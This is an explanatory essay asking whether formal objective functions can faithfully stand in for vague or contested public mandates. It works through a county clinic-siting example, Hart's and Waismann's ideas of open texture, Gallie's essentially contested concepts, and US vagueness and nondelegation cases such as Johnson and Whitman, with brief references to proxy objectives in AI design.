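# Can a formal objective function faithfully stand in for a contested public purpose?

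## What is a formal objective, and what makes a public purpose contested?

A mandate is a legal or political instruction that tells a public body what purpose to serve, such as setting fair rates, protecting health or acting in the public interest. An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that a person or a machine can look for the outcome with the highest number. Economists, officials and designers of AI systems often work from an objective function where the legislature supplied only a mandate, as when they rank hospital sites by a score, add up the effects of a safety rule in money, or train a program to maximize a reward. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of the original purpose the objective function preserves. They disagree most over words like "fair", which people share even though they dispute what fairness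 requires.

Suppose a county must give its residents "fair and adequate access" to care and has money for one new clinic. Clinic A would shorten the journey of 900 residents, 100 of them without cars. Clinic B would shorten the journey of 600, 300 of them without cars. An analyst who counts every resident equally recommends A. A colleague who counts each person without a car three times gets 800 + 3 × 100 = 1,100 for A and 300 + 3 × 300 = 1,200 for B, and recommends B. The mandate doesn't specify either weighting.

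### Weights, constraints and proxies

Both analysts use the same formula:

score = residents with cars + *w* × residents without cars

The weight *w* is a number that sets how much one consideration counts relative to another. Clinic A scores 800 + 100*w* and clinic B scores 300 + 300*w*, so they tie when *w* is 2.5. A scores higher when *w* is below 2.5 and B when it is above.

A constraint, unlike a weight, is a condition that an option must meet before its score matters. If the county required any new clinic to serve at least 200 people without cars, A would be ruled out no matter how many more drivers it served. The weight would still set the rate at which the county trades access for one group of residents against access for the other, but only among options that meet the minimum.

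The formula also uses proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the things that matter. The county cares whether people see a doctor when they need one, but the analysts count shortened journeys because they have a road map and no record of missed appointments. Car ownership is also a proxy, since a family counts as having a car even if someone takes its only one to work at six every morning.

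Machine learning has the same structure. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a program that labels pictures. Its designers want it to correctly label pictures it has never seen. They cannot give a computer that goal directly, so they write a function, such as the probability that the predicted label matches the true one, and adjust the program to increase it. If the function is a good proxy, increasing it also brings the designers closer to their goal. But the program has access only to the function, and nothing in its training corrects the function if it is a poor proxy.

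*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a technical objective that doesn't match its goal. Engineers who translate "drive safely" as "always give way" may end up with a car that never turns at a busy intersection. The paper lists measuring the fit between a technical objective and a policy goal as an unsolved problem, and also calls for making clear how the objective fits the goal. Proxies can also become less reliable once people aim at them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The county's difficulty arises earlier, since the two analysts disagree even though the data are correct and nobody has gamed anything.

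### Ambiguous, vague, open-textured, contested

The phrase "fair and adequate access to care" leaves several kinds of question open, and a method for resolving one kind can be useless for another.

"Care" is ambiguous because the county may have meant only medical treatment, or help at home as well. Dowding and Bosworth (2018), in *Ambiguity and vagueness in political terminology*, give the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young ones. A drafter resolves ambiguity by saying which meaning applies.

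"Adequate" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. A ten-minute trip to a doctor is adequate and a four-hour trip is not, but no particular minute marks the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates the puzzle with a law against driving on bald tires. A new tire is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber cannot make it bald. Repeating that reasoning for each molecule leads to the conclusion that no tire is ever bald. Lawmakers avoid the problem by drawing a line, such as a minimum tread depth. Dowding and Bosworth call such lines coding decisions. No line is uniquely correct, and the choice between nearby lines usually makes little difference. For example, a county that sets its limit at thirty minutes rather than thirty-two probably does not undermine its mandate.

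Open texture is harder to fix. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945. As *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) restates it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example was gold. Chemists can define it precisely, yet a substance might turn up that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," Waismann wrote. A drafter can make "tall" more precise because the doubtful cases fall within a known range, but can't do the same for cases nobody has imagined. "Mother" was clear enough until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. For the county, the unforeseen case might be the video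 appointment. A rule that defines access as a thirty-minute drive is precise, but it gives no sensible way to decide whether a patient with a laptop has access.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the term into law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart attributed the difficulty to two human handicaps, ignorance of fact and "indeterminacy of aim". The second matters more for objective functions. The town had decided that quiet was worth more than motor traffic, but not whether it was worth more than children's play, because that question had not come up. Whoever rules on the toy car therefore has to settle a part of the aim that the town left undecided.

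Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things, and that a loose translation of Waismann's German phrase for "the porosity of concepts" hid the difference. If so, Hart's version is the one that poses a problem for a formula. Hart worried that fixing meanings too firmly settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". An objective function by definition gives every outcome a number, including outcomes its author never considered. A town that had scored its park by decibels, for example, would have had an answer for the toy car from the day it adopted the score.

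The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a real case of this sort, the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951). A statute required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tires. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him. The appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle under the statute, though the Lord Chief Justice conceded that the dictionary definition suggested otherwise. The court reasoned that the statute was meant in part to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage.

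Legislatures can allow for such surprises by choosing between rules and standards. A rule fixes its trigger in advance, such as a limit of 55 mph. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, leaves a judgement to whoever applies it. Hart thought rules worked well where one feature of a situation almost always dominates the rest, as with killing. He observed that where the relevant features vary too much, a legislature may demand a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and leave an agency to make detailed rules after hearing arguments. Extreme cases remain clear, such as an extortionate rate, which is unfair on any view. Hart expected cases between the extremes to be settled by a reasonable compromise among interests, with no single right answer. Legislatures also have political reasons to prefer standards. An objective function can take in far more facts than a speed limit does, but it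 still resembles a rule because someone fixes in advance what each fact is worth.

Two members of the county board may agree on every fact about both clinics, predict the same outcomes, and still disagree about what is fair. One thinks fairness means helping as many residents as possible, each counting equally, while the other thinks it means starting with those who have least. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gave such concepts their name. We use a concept of this kind to praise an achievement that has several parts. People can rank the parts differently without being absurd, and changing circumstances can reshape the achievement in unpredictable ways. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word. One of Gallie's examples was democracy, in which some people put the power to remove governments first, others equal access to office, and others active participation.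 Another was social justice, which some base on reward for merit and others on provision for a decent life.

Gallie explained the idea through an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Some teams bowl for speed, others for direction or spin. There are no points or judges, and each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays the game best. Gallie doubted that anyone could run this championship on a quantitative system, since no general principle could show that a team that had perfected speed had done better than one that had perfected direction. This is close to a direct objection to scoring clinics for fairness, except that the county has to decide where to build, even though Gallie's teams never have to settle on a winner.

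Dowding and Bosworth recommend trying to resolve such disputes with more precise labels. Where one theorist uses "freedom" for non-interference and another for non-domination, they would write freedom-N and freedom-R and stop arguing over the word. They concede that this leaves the real disagreement, which is about which of the two a society should promote. They also find that some political terms combine conflicting intuitions, so each precise version puts certain criteria first and none covers everything the old word covered. Labelling the county's two ideas fair-1 and fair-2 would not settle what its mandate to be fair requires.

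Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a long study of the literature that followed Gallie, judges that attempts to prove that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Gallie's strongest claim, that argument can never resolve these disputes, is therefore too uncertain to rely on. The clinic case requires only that informed people now disagree about fairness for reasons they can state, and that a definition would not end the disagreement.

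Research on algorithms offers plenty of evidence of this. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes over rival mathematical definitions of fairness are really about what fairness is, even though they look like disputes about measurement. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) finds that a measure meant to express equality tolerates severe discrimination against a few people if they are a small enough share of the population. A head count similarly obscures the 100 residents without cars near clinic A, because they are a small part of the total of 900.

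### Three tests of faithfulness

Here, a formula is faithful to a mandate if it meets three conditions. Its results should match the judgments of people applying the mandate properly. Those results should rest on the same reasons as the judgments. And the same people should remain entitled to settle what the mandate means and to revise that meaning later.

Suppose the county's elected board holds hearings and chooses clinic B. Its members explain that the 300 people without cars near B cannot reach any doctor by bus, and that access is inadequate while anyone is stranded like that. The formula with a weight of three also selects B, so it passes the test of matching the board's verdict.

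If 101 more drivers move in near clinic A, its score rises to 901 + 300 = 1,201, and A wins by one point. The board's reason has not changed, because the same 300 people are still stranded. The formula had been trading stranded people against drivers' convenience all along, and the totals happened to favour B. A resident who appealed against the original decision would also have noticed the difference, because people can dispute the claim that no one should be without a way to reach a doctor, but not that 1,200 is more than 1,100.

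A good analyst can repair this. A constraint that puts people who cannot reach a doctor ahead of everyone else would follow the board's reasoning much more closely than any weight. But suppose the analyst works for a contractor and a county ordinance requires the board to build whatever the contractor's model ranks highest. When video appointments arrive some years later and residents ask the board to reconsider what "access" means, the board no longer has the power to do so. The formula may still match the verdict the board would have given and its reasons, but it fails because the board has lost its authority over the decision.

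This last failure matters even when the outcome is right because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one purpose of law is to settle who decides. If a magistrate fines Burr five shillings, a bailiff must collect five shillings. A bailiff who treated the fine as only one consideration in working out what Burr should pay would take over a power that belongs to the court, even if the bailiff's own sum came to five shillings.

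### Two opening positions

People who favour formalizing point out that the county will build only one of the two clinics, so it must decide whether to favour residents without cars enough to choose B over A. They argue that the formula adds no new value judgement but makes the existing one visible, and that residents can see from the break-even figure of 2.5 exactly what they are arguing about. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) finds no way to avoid the normative choices inside such concepts, which supports the premise but not necessarily the remedy. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that words alone are a poor basis for reasoning about values. It cites the principle "The AI should be fun", which came from an exercise in writing rules for an AI system with the public. Nobody can apply that principle consistently across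 settings, and when a system guided by such text does harm, its designers have trouble finding out why.

Opponents reply that the formula replaces the purpose with another one. *Metis AI* (2026) holds that contested concepts by their nature resist operational definition, because a community's continuing practice fixes what they mean in a new case. On this view, the break-even figure misdescribes the board, because a vote for B implies a weight above 2.5 only if the members were adding people up, and in the example they were not. Shen and colleagues make the technical version of this point, which is that many different objectives fit the same observed choices, so the choices do not identify a unique one. Some philosophers add that certain values have no common unit.

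Letting the public set the number doesn't obviously help either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes what the target should be from what people want, and cites work by Baum and Slavkovik arguing that adding up preferences can simply move the value judgement elsewhere. A county that surveyed its residents about *w* would still have to decide whom to ask, and whether the answers of people without cars should count for more.

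Both camps accept that someone has to choose, but they disagree about whether choosing a site is the same act as choosing a weight. A board that picks B decides only that case, on its facts, while a board that adopts a weight of three also settles later comparisons before knowing anything about them. Opponents call this Hart's error of deciding in the dark. Defenders answer that residents of the next town are owed the same treatment as residents of this one, and that a board free to weigh each site afresh can favour its friends.

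## Why are public mandates written in vague terms?

Legislatures often use a vague word where they could have used a number. In 1915 Ohio's code used both to limit the speed of cars. One section set limits of eight miles an hour in the closely built-up parts of a town, fifteen in the rest of the town and twenty outside it. The section before it banned any speed "greater than is reasonable or proper", given the road's width, traffic and use. That August E. E. Schaeffer drove through the village of Fairport, where children were playing in the street, and killed a boy not yet three years old. The state estimated his speed at 25 to 30 miles an hour, while he said it was eight. When the trial judge made the prosecutors choose which section to rely on, they chose the one without a number, and the jury convicted Schaeffer of manslaughter.

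On appeal, Schaeffer's lawyers argued that nobody could know in advance what "reasonable" meant, and that two juries might judge the same speed differently. In *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), Judge Wanamaker, writing for the Ohio Supreme Court, conceded that juries would differ. He answered that they also differ over "reasonable doubt", and courts trust them to apply that standard in murder trials. He thought a numerical limit would be worse, because the same speed can be dangerous on one street and safe on another. A single limit that guarded against every danger would have to be the lowest speed that is ever safe, and some situations are perilous even at six or eight miles an hour. At eight miles an hour, Schaeffer would have complied exactly with the numerical section, yet a jury could still have found that speed too fast for a street full of small children.

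### What precision is good for

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott generalized the case for laws like Ohio's in "The Value of Vagueness" (2011). Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, sets out Endicott's argument at length and accepts about half of it. Endicott says a precise law has "guidance value" because it tells people what they may do, and "process value" because it tells officials how to apply it, so they can close a dispute without much argument. But law guides conduct for some purpose, and Endicott judges both precision and vagueness by how well they serve that purpose.

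A precise rule can be arbitrary relative to its own purpose. In *Marry me a little*, Moreso compares two people in Spain who commit the same crime on the same day, one on his eighteenth birthday and the other a day before hers. The first faces a criminal trial and the second a juvenile court, though nothing about their maturity explains the difference. Most people accept this arbitrariness in voting and drinking ages. Assessing every voter's maturity would be very expensive and would leave voters at the mercy of officials. Arbitrariness is a bigger problem for speed limits, because a flat limit treats an empty road at dawn the same as a crowded crossing.

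Endicott next claims that precision is sometimes impossible. Britain's Children and Young Persons Act of 1933 prohibits the "neglect" of children without listing what counts. Children need many things from their parents, and parents can fail to provide any of them. If the Act instead set a minimum number of meals, doctor's visits and hours of company, courts would convict some decent parents and let some cruel ones go free.

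Asgeirsson adds that a precise term is an adequate substitute for a vague one if officials' errors under it, weighted by severity, would total no more than their errors under the vague term. An age limit passes this test as a stand-in for maturity. A list of parental duties fails as a stand-in for neglect because it would lead officials to leave many neglected children at home and prosecute many blameless parents, and both errors are grave. The test is useful, but applying it requires deciding how much worse the first error is than the second, a comparison that the vague word let the legislature avoid.

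Writing a number into a law doesn't remove all doubt. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, opens with an Ontario regulation that forbids taking a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long. He asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below it, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres against a ruler and six with a tape. The drafters presumably chose a number to avoid a phrase like "large bullfrog". This left fewer doubtful cases, which is usually the most a drafter can hope for.

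The last part of Endicott's argument is that a vague standard gives someone the power to decide, and the legislature may have good reason to want that person to decide. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act of 1977 lets judges decide which clauses limiting a company's liability are "reasonable". Endicott thinks judges suit the job because they hear both sides and build up precedents. Similarly, if Parliament sets no minimum age for babysitters, parents decide whether a particular fourteen-year-old can do the job.

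The same vague word can empower an agency in one country and judges in another. Moreso describes a doctrine that Spanish courts adopted from Germany. Government departments there argued that words like "proportional" left the decision to them. The courts replied that even if such a word is indeterminate in the abstract, it has one right application in each case, and judges may check whether the department found it. Hart, by contrast, had left it to the agency to reach its own compromise in such cases.

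Endicott also hopes that uncertainty will improve behaviour, since a company unsure of its liability may take more care or buy insurance. The evidence is mixed. Asgeirsson cites an experiment by Feldman and Teichman (2008) in which more people would go ahead with a questionable act when its legality was unclear but enforcement was certain than when it was clearly illegal but the chance of enforcement was 50%. A simple calculation gives both situations the same expected penalty. He also cites work suggesting that vague law can make people spend too much on precautions. Asgeirsson also doubts that judges are experts in the purpose of negligence law, because lawyers themselves disagree about whether it should correct wrongs, spread losses or reduce the total cost of accidents. These objections weaken Endicott's claims about incentives and judicial expertise, but not his claim about arbitrariness.

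### Standards that make people reason

Schaeffer complained that the speed law gave him no guidance. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, uses the case as his central example and disagrees. A driver under a numerical limit checks the speedometer, while one under Ohio's standard has to look at the road, notice the children and work out a suitable speed. The law guides that reasoning by naming the things to consider. Waldron thinks such a standard respects people's dignity at least as much as a rule does, since it treats them as able to reason about how to act.

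A better formula might not satisfy Waldron. Suppose a town installed electronic signs that recalculated the speed limit every minute from the width of the street, the traffic and the number of pedestrians. This would meet Wanamaker's objection to fixed numbers but not Waldron's, because the engineers would have done the reasoning once, in advance, and drivers would still only be reading a number. But a parent on High Street might gladly accept some loss of dignity for drivers in return for slower cars. Waldron's argument is stronger for mandates to officials, because a legislature that asks for "fair" decisions usually wants somebody to think about fairness each time.

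Waldron later limited the idea in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016). People apply a standard to themselves before the police and courts apply it to them, and he concedes that the two applications may differ. He says that words like "reasonable" work best where there is good reason to expect the two to agree. Careful driving is a promising case because most jurors in 1917 had at least used the same streets. Wanamaker made a similar assumption when he refused to require a definition of "reasonable", because he thought the average juror knew the word as well as any judge. He added that the trial judge should have told the jury to compare Schaeffer with an ordinarily prudent person.

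Ohio later combined the two approaches. In *Eshner v. City of Lakewood* (1929), the same court found that a city's flat limit of 25 miles an hour conflicted with the state standard because it ignored the width of the road and the traffic. The Ohio Revised Code's later *Section 4511.21 Speed limits* (2017) still forbids speeds that are not "reasonable or proper", including speeds that are too low, but it also lists speeds that are prima facie lawful, meaning lawful unless the evidence shows otherwise. The listed speeds give drivers a number to plan by, and the standard overrides that number when the road is unusual.

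### Does the vagueness do the work?

So far "vague" has covered both terms that are unspecific and terms that have blurred boundaries. Soames, in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. She replied that this was too vague, because the insurance could cover children up to their 26th birthday. The children were clearly over 21, but his answer wasn't specific enough to show whether they could be covered. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, uses the word "generality" for a term's application to a wide variety of cases, as "person" applies to both pianists and retirees. Neither generality nor vagueness implies the other, but many defences of vague law are actually defences of general law.

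In "Vagueness Has No Function in Law" (2001), the philosopher Roy Sorensen distinguishes doubtful cases that someone could resolve from those that nobody could. Two anglers who can't tell by eye whether a fish counts as big may settle it with a ruler, but no instrument will settle whether a patch of chartreuse is green. Sorensen grants that Congress gains by leaving some of the resolvable cases to an agency. Its members may not know whether a way of recycling waste is "environmentally safe", for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency can find out. But he argues that Congress gains nothing by handing over the unresolvable cases, which in his view are the only truly vague ones, because the agency can't discover an answer that doesn't exist. Judges are in a worse position, because they must announce answers to these cases without being able to believe they have found them.

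Lanius replies that a verdict does not only report what the law already was, but also declares someone liable and, in hard cases, makes new law, so a judge can give it honestly without claiming that the word settled the matter. He adds that vague words save legislators time and give officials real discretion. His main example is the US Supreme Court's 1955 order that schools desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Lanius argues that only cases without an answer could have provided the flexibility the Court wanted, because if each case had a single correct answer, the Court could in theory have worked it out beforehand. But the Court did not in fact know what each district would face, and that was reason enough to leave the timing to others, whether or not the phrase had any unanswerable cases.

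The episode also shows that Waldron's condition can fail. Many of the officials who applied the phrase opposed desegregation, so nobody could expect them to judge as the Court would. In *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education* (1969), the Court ruled that school districts could no longer rely on the phrase.

Asgeirsson has a better answer to Sorensen. When a word doesn't settle a case, a court asks whether the thing ought to count, given the law's purpose. The English judges did this when they counted Burr's chicken coop as a vehicle because its iron wheels could damage the road. The legislature benefits from leaving such questions until they arise. For example, a US statute on drive-by shootings punishes firing into a crowd in a way that causes "grave risk" to life. Asgeirsson imagines a gunman with rubber bullets. Congress could try to write a formula covering every projectile, distance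 and density of crowd, but most combinations would never occur, and a court has to decide only the ones that do. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that the legislature still benefits even if vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, since a law's purpose may be evidence of where the boundary lies.

Asgeirsson defends vague law against Sorensen, but he thinks Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with a benefit that comes from another feature of words. "Neglect" covers so many kinds of conduct because it has several dimensions, such as food, medical care and company, and no common unit measures them all. No set number of missed meals, for example, equals a missed vaccination. Words like this are also vague, in that their boundaries are blurred, but the vagueness is a by-product. Asgeirsson compares it to the facial twitch of a boxer who can't throw a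 punch without first giving it away. The boxer has to twitch to land a punch, but the twitch doesn't help him land it. Similarly, a legislature that wants to cover every kind of neglect has to accept some vagueness, but the vagueness isn't what lets the word cover them.

Moreso is not fully persuaded by Asgeirsson's account. He thinks that, on this account, open-ended words are a remedy for our inability to foresee every case, so legislators who could foresee everything would have no use for them. He prefers Waldron's view that deliberation is valuable in itself. On that view, a world of complete and mechanical rules would be worse than ours, and vagueness may recover some of its value. Silk doubts that vagueness and incommensurability are as closely tied as Endicott and Asgeirsson believe. Two jobs may be impossible to rank because one pays more and the other has better hours, without "better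 job" being vague in the way that "bald" is.

For anyone who wants to turn a mandate into a formula, the distinction matters more than the question of which feature deserves the credit. Along a single dimension, a formula can sharpen a word at little cost, as the county's thirty-minute limit on journeys does for "adequate". Moreso's example of income tax goes further, since a schedule can avoid the line altogether. Nobody has to decide who is "rich", because a slightly higher income produces a slightly higher bill, and the law is both precise and even-handed. (The rates themselves remain as contested as anything in politics.)

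The exchange rate between dimensions is different. In the clinic example, it was the weight on residents without cars, and it decided which site won. The board members disagreed about how much those residents should count relative to everyone else, so an analyst who picks the weight sides with one of them. People also dispute whether a correct rate exists, because they disagree about whether competing values share a scale. Even if it does exist, the phrase "fair and adequate access" doesn't specify it.

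Raffman (2016), in *Vagueness in Law*, argues that when a court has to draw a sharp line through cases that differ only by small steps, the difficulty comes from the lack of clear breaks in the facts, not from the wording of the statute. This explanation fits travel times well, but it doesn't fit the weight, where the difficulty is that people want different things.

### Agreement or evasion

Legislators may also leave the exchange rate out because they could never agree on one. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. People with different ultimate theories can support the same measure without invoking those theories. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some supporters think that humans have duties to other species, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant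 will yield a medicine. Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "equality" but disagree about the cases it covers. "Fair and adequate access" is such a phrase.

Vague wording can help a mandate pass. Suppose nine legislators drafted the county's mandate. Three want every resident to count equally, three want people without cars to count triple, and three oppose any new clinic. "Fair and adequate access" passes by six votes to three. If each group of supporters would rather have no law than the other group's formula, a bill containing either formula gets only three votes. The supporters might still compromise on a weight of two, but that would require somebody to concede, which the vague phrase doesn't. Asgeirsson likewise thinks that lawmakers sometimes do better to leave a law's content unclear than not to legislate at all.

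An agency that later builds an objective function from such a law has to make a choice that lawmakers never agreed on. The endangered species statute passed because nobody had to choose among the reasons for protecting species. A formula for stable ecosystems would direct the most money to species that others depend on, while one for undiscovered medicines would favour little-studied plants. If the duty is owed to each species, perhaps they should all count the same.

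Critics see the same silence as a way to avoid responsibility. David Schoenbrod's *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) argues that members of Congress vote for popular goals, leave an agency to impose the costs, and then join their constituents in complaining about the agency. On this view, the nine legislators did not compromise, because six of them took credit for "fair access" and left a county board to make the decisions that would disappoint half the people who wanted it.

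*Vagueness and Nondelegation* (2022) imagines an extreme example, a statute that punishes anyone who engages in "morally blameworthy conduct" or lacks good moral character. The article asks whether the fault in such a law is that citizens can't tell what it forbids, or that Congress has handed its own power to prosecutors and judges. US constitutional law has a separate doctrine for each complaint. Schoenbrod's charge is about politics, though, and a law could satisfy both doctrines and still be evasive.

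The text of a law rarely shows whether legislators were compromising or evading a choice, since the same words can serve for both. It helps to ask what they could have written instead. Parliament in 1933 had no workable list of the ways to neglect a child, so its failure to give details is easy to excuse. Legislators who don't specify how much weight to give residents without cars already have all the information that an agency will later have. They are declining to choose, and their defence has to be that a law that leaves the choice open is better than no law.

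That defence is often a good one, but it assumes that whoever makes the choice later will do so in public and can be held accountable for it. Schoenbrod's charge therefore somewhat supports formalizing when legislators vote on the formula, because a legislator who votes for a weight of three has to defend it at the next election. It doesn't support a formula that an agency's contractor writes after the vote, because no elected person has then chosen the weight that determines who gets the clinic.

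## When does the law require a mandate to be precise?

American courts sometimes strike down a law for loose wording under one of two constitutional doctrines. The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from due process and mainly protects people whom the government wants to punish. The nondelegation doctrine comes from Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and it limits what Congress may leave to others. If Congress had written "fair and adequate access", a challenge would rest on nondelegation, because the phrase sets a goal for officials and imposes no penalty on residents. Such challenges rarely succeed. The Supreme Court has struck down many laws for vagueness, but it has found only twice, both times in 1935, that Congress gave the executive branch too little guidance.

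### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it punishes, or if it is so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a city ban on sidewalk behavior "annoying to persons passing by". A person about to sing on a street corner couldn't know whether the song would annoy anyone, and a police officer could treat almost anybody as annoying. Courts usually cite *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) for both parts of the rule. That case concerned a California law requiring people who loitered or wandered the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification. The state never specified what that meant, so each officer decided who had complied.

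These are separate defects. If the Cincinnati police had held every singer to a secret decibel limit, they would have enforced the ban consistently, but the singers would still have had no warning of what was banned.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court heard the appeal of Samuel Johnson, who had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. That crime normally carried up to ten years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence to at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. The Act's definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes with explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The trial judge counted one of Johnson's earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barreled shotgun,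 as a violent felony and sentenced him to fifteen years.

Besides interpreting "serious," judges had to work out what conduct to assess. Under an earlier ruling, they could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun, and instead had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, quoted another judge's questions about how anyone could do this: "A survey? Expert evidence? Google? Gut instinct?" In a 2007 case on attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while Scalia, dissenting, had imagined somebody shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Nothing in the statute showed which was the ordinary case. After choosing one, a judge still had to decide whether its risk was serious, guided only by the four crimes the statute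 named, which are not equally dangerous. Scalia allowed that either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but held that together they violated due process.

The government warned that dozens of other laws punish people for creating a "substantial" or "grave" risk. Scalia answered that almost all of those laws would survive, because courts apply them to what a defendant did on a particular occasion. By that reasoning, Ohio could still convict Schaeffer for driving faster than was "reasonable or proper", because his jurors were judging how he drove on a particular street.

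Replacing "serious" with a number, such as "at least a 10% chance of injury", would not have saved the clause, because judges would still not have known which burglary to compare with the threshold. Justice Samuel Alito proposed in dissent that judges look at the defendant's real conduct, which would have helped much more. The majority refused, partly because the Act counted convictions rather than conduct, and partly because the record of an old guilty plea may not contain the facts. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause as vague* (2015) asked whether the real problem was this practice of judging the category of crime instead of the act. Scalia's defence of the other risk laws suggests that this practice was largely the problem.

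A more detailed formula might have worked better than a single number. In 2009 the Court used a statistical report to decide that failing to report to prison was not a violent felony. Scalia objected that no comparable reports existed for tens of thousands of other crimes, and that the available studies might be skewed towards rarer forms of an offence. Congress could in principle have commissioned the missing figures and set a cut-off. Johnson would then have had fair notice, because he could have looked up his crime in a table. But his sentence would have depended on how dangerous other people with the same conviction had been, and the Court did not need to decide whether that would be just.

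In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the ruling to a similar clause in the federal criminal code, which Congress had incorporated into immigration law. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, found the same combination of an imagined ordinary case and an ill-defined level of risk, and the Court held the clause void.

### How much pollution is too much?

Fourteen years before *Johnson*, Scalia had been more tolerant of a vague phrase in an instruction to an agency. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" and that leave "an adequate margin of safety". Some pollutants make nobody ill below a certain concentration, so the agency can find that threshold and set the standard a margin below it. Ozone and fine particles have no known safe level, so any standard above zero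 permits some harm, and someone has to decide how much to allow.

In 1997 the EPA set its ozone standard at 0.08 parts per million. It reasoned that the better-established health effects below that level were temporary and reversible, that the more serious ones were less certain, and that 0.07 would come close to peak background levels in some places. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. As Adler (2000) recounts in *American Trucking and the Revival (?) of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, Judge Stephen Williams wrote in 1999 that the EPA had said little more than that less pollution is healthier. He wrote that its reasoning would let it choose any level between zero and just under the concentrations of London's killer fog. The EPA lacked "any determinate criterion for drawing lines" and had "failed to state intelligibly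 how much is too much".

The court sent the standards back so that the EPA could find such a criterion itself. It suggested, as one possibility, a "generic unit of harm" into which the agency could convert the various effects of dirty air. The court was close to asking for an objective function, since such a unit would let the EPA add up coughs, hospital admissions and early deaths on one scale and stop at a chosen total. Adler thought the idea might be too simple for many conflicting studies. He also thought the court had given too little credit to the EPA's reasoning, which depended on the kind of harm people would suffer as well as the amount.

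In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on delegation without a dissent. Since 1928 the Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Scalia held that the Clean Air Act supplied one, because "requisite" means neither lower nor higher than necessary. The Court had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much. It had let the Attorney General control a drug when that was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard" to public safety, though Congress had not defined how imminent the hazard must be. It had also let wartime agencies recover "excess profits" from contractors, though Congress had not specified how much profit was excessive.

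Scalia's reading of "requisite" doesn't settle how strict the ozone standard should be. If every concentration of ozone does some damage, no level is exactly what health requires until someone decides how much damage to accept. The Court accepted that applying a law usually involves some judgements of degree, and left this one to the EPA.

Scalia also rejected the lower court's remedy, which was to let the EPA repair the law by binding itself to a rule. If Congress had given the agency no guidance, choosing that rule would be lawmaking, which the Constitution reserves to Congress. The same reasoning applies to any agency formula. Suppose Congress had enacted the clinic mandate and a federal analyst had then given people without cars a weight of three. The agency might have good practical reasons to adopt that weight, but it would not affect whether the mandate was constitutional, because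 that depends on the guidance Congress itself gave.

The other holding in *Whitman* concerned money. Industry wanted the EPA to consider what its standards would cost, and it had an ingenious argument that cost is itself a matter of health. A very strict standard might close whole industries, and the workers who lost their jobs might become ill through poverty. Scalia called this "unquestionably true" but held that the Act barred the EPA from considering it. Congress had mentioned costs expressly in many other sections of the Act and left them out of this one, and in Scalia's phrase it does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". States could weigh costs later, when they chose how to meet the standard. (Under some other statutes, the Court has since let agencies consider costs or required them to.)

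Under the two holdings, Congress left open how much harm was acceptable but settled which effects count. An EPA analyst designing an objective function could have scored ozone levels by asthma attacks and deaths, using judgement to weight them, but could not have added a term for compliance costs, however well it predicted people's overall welfare.

### A charge without a number

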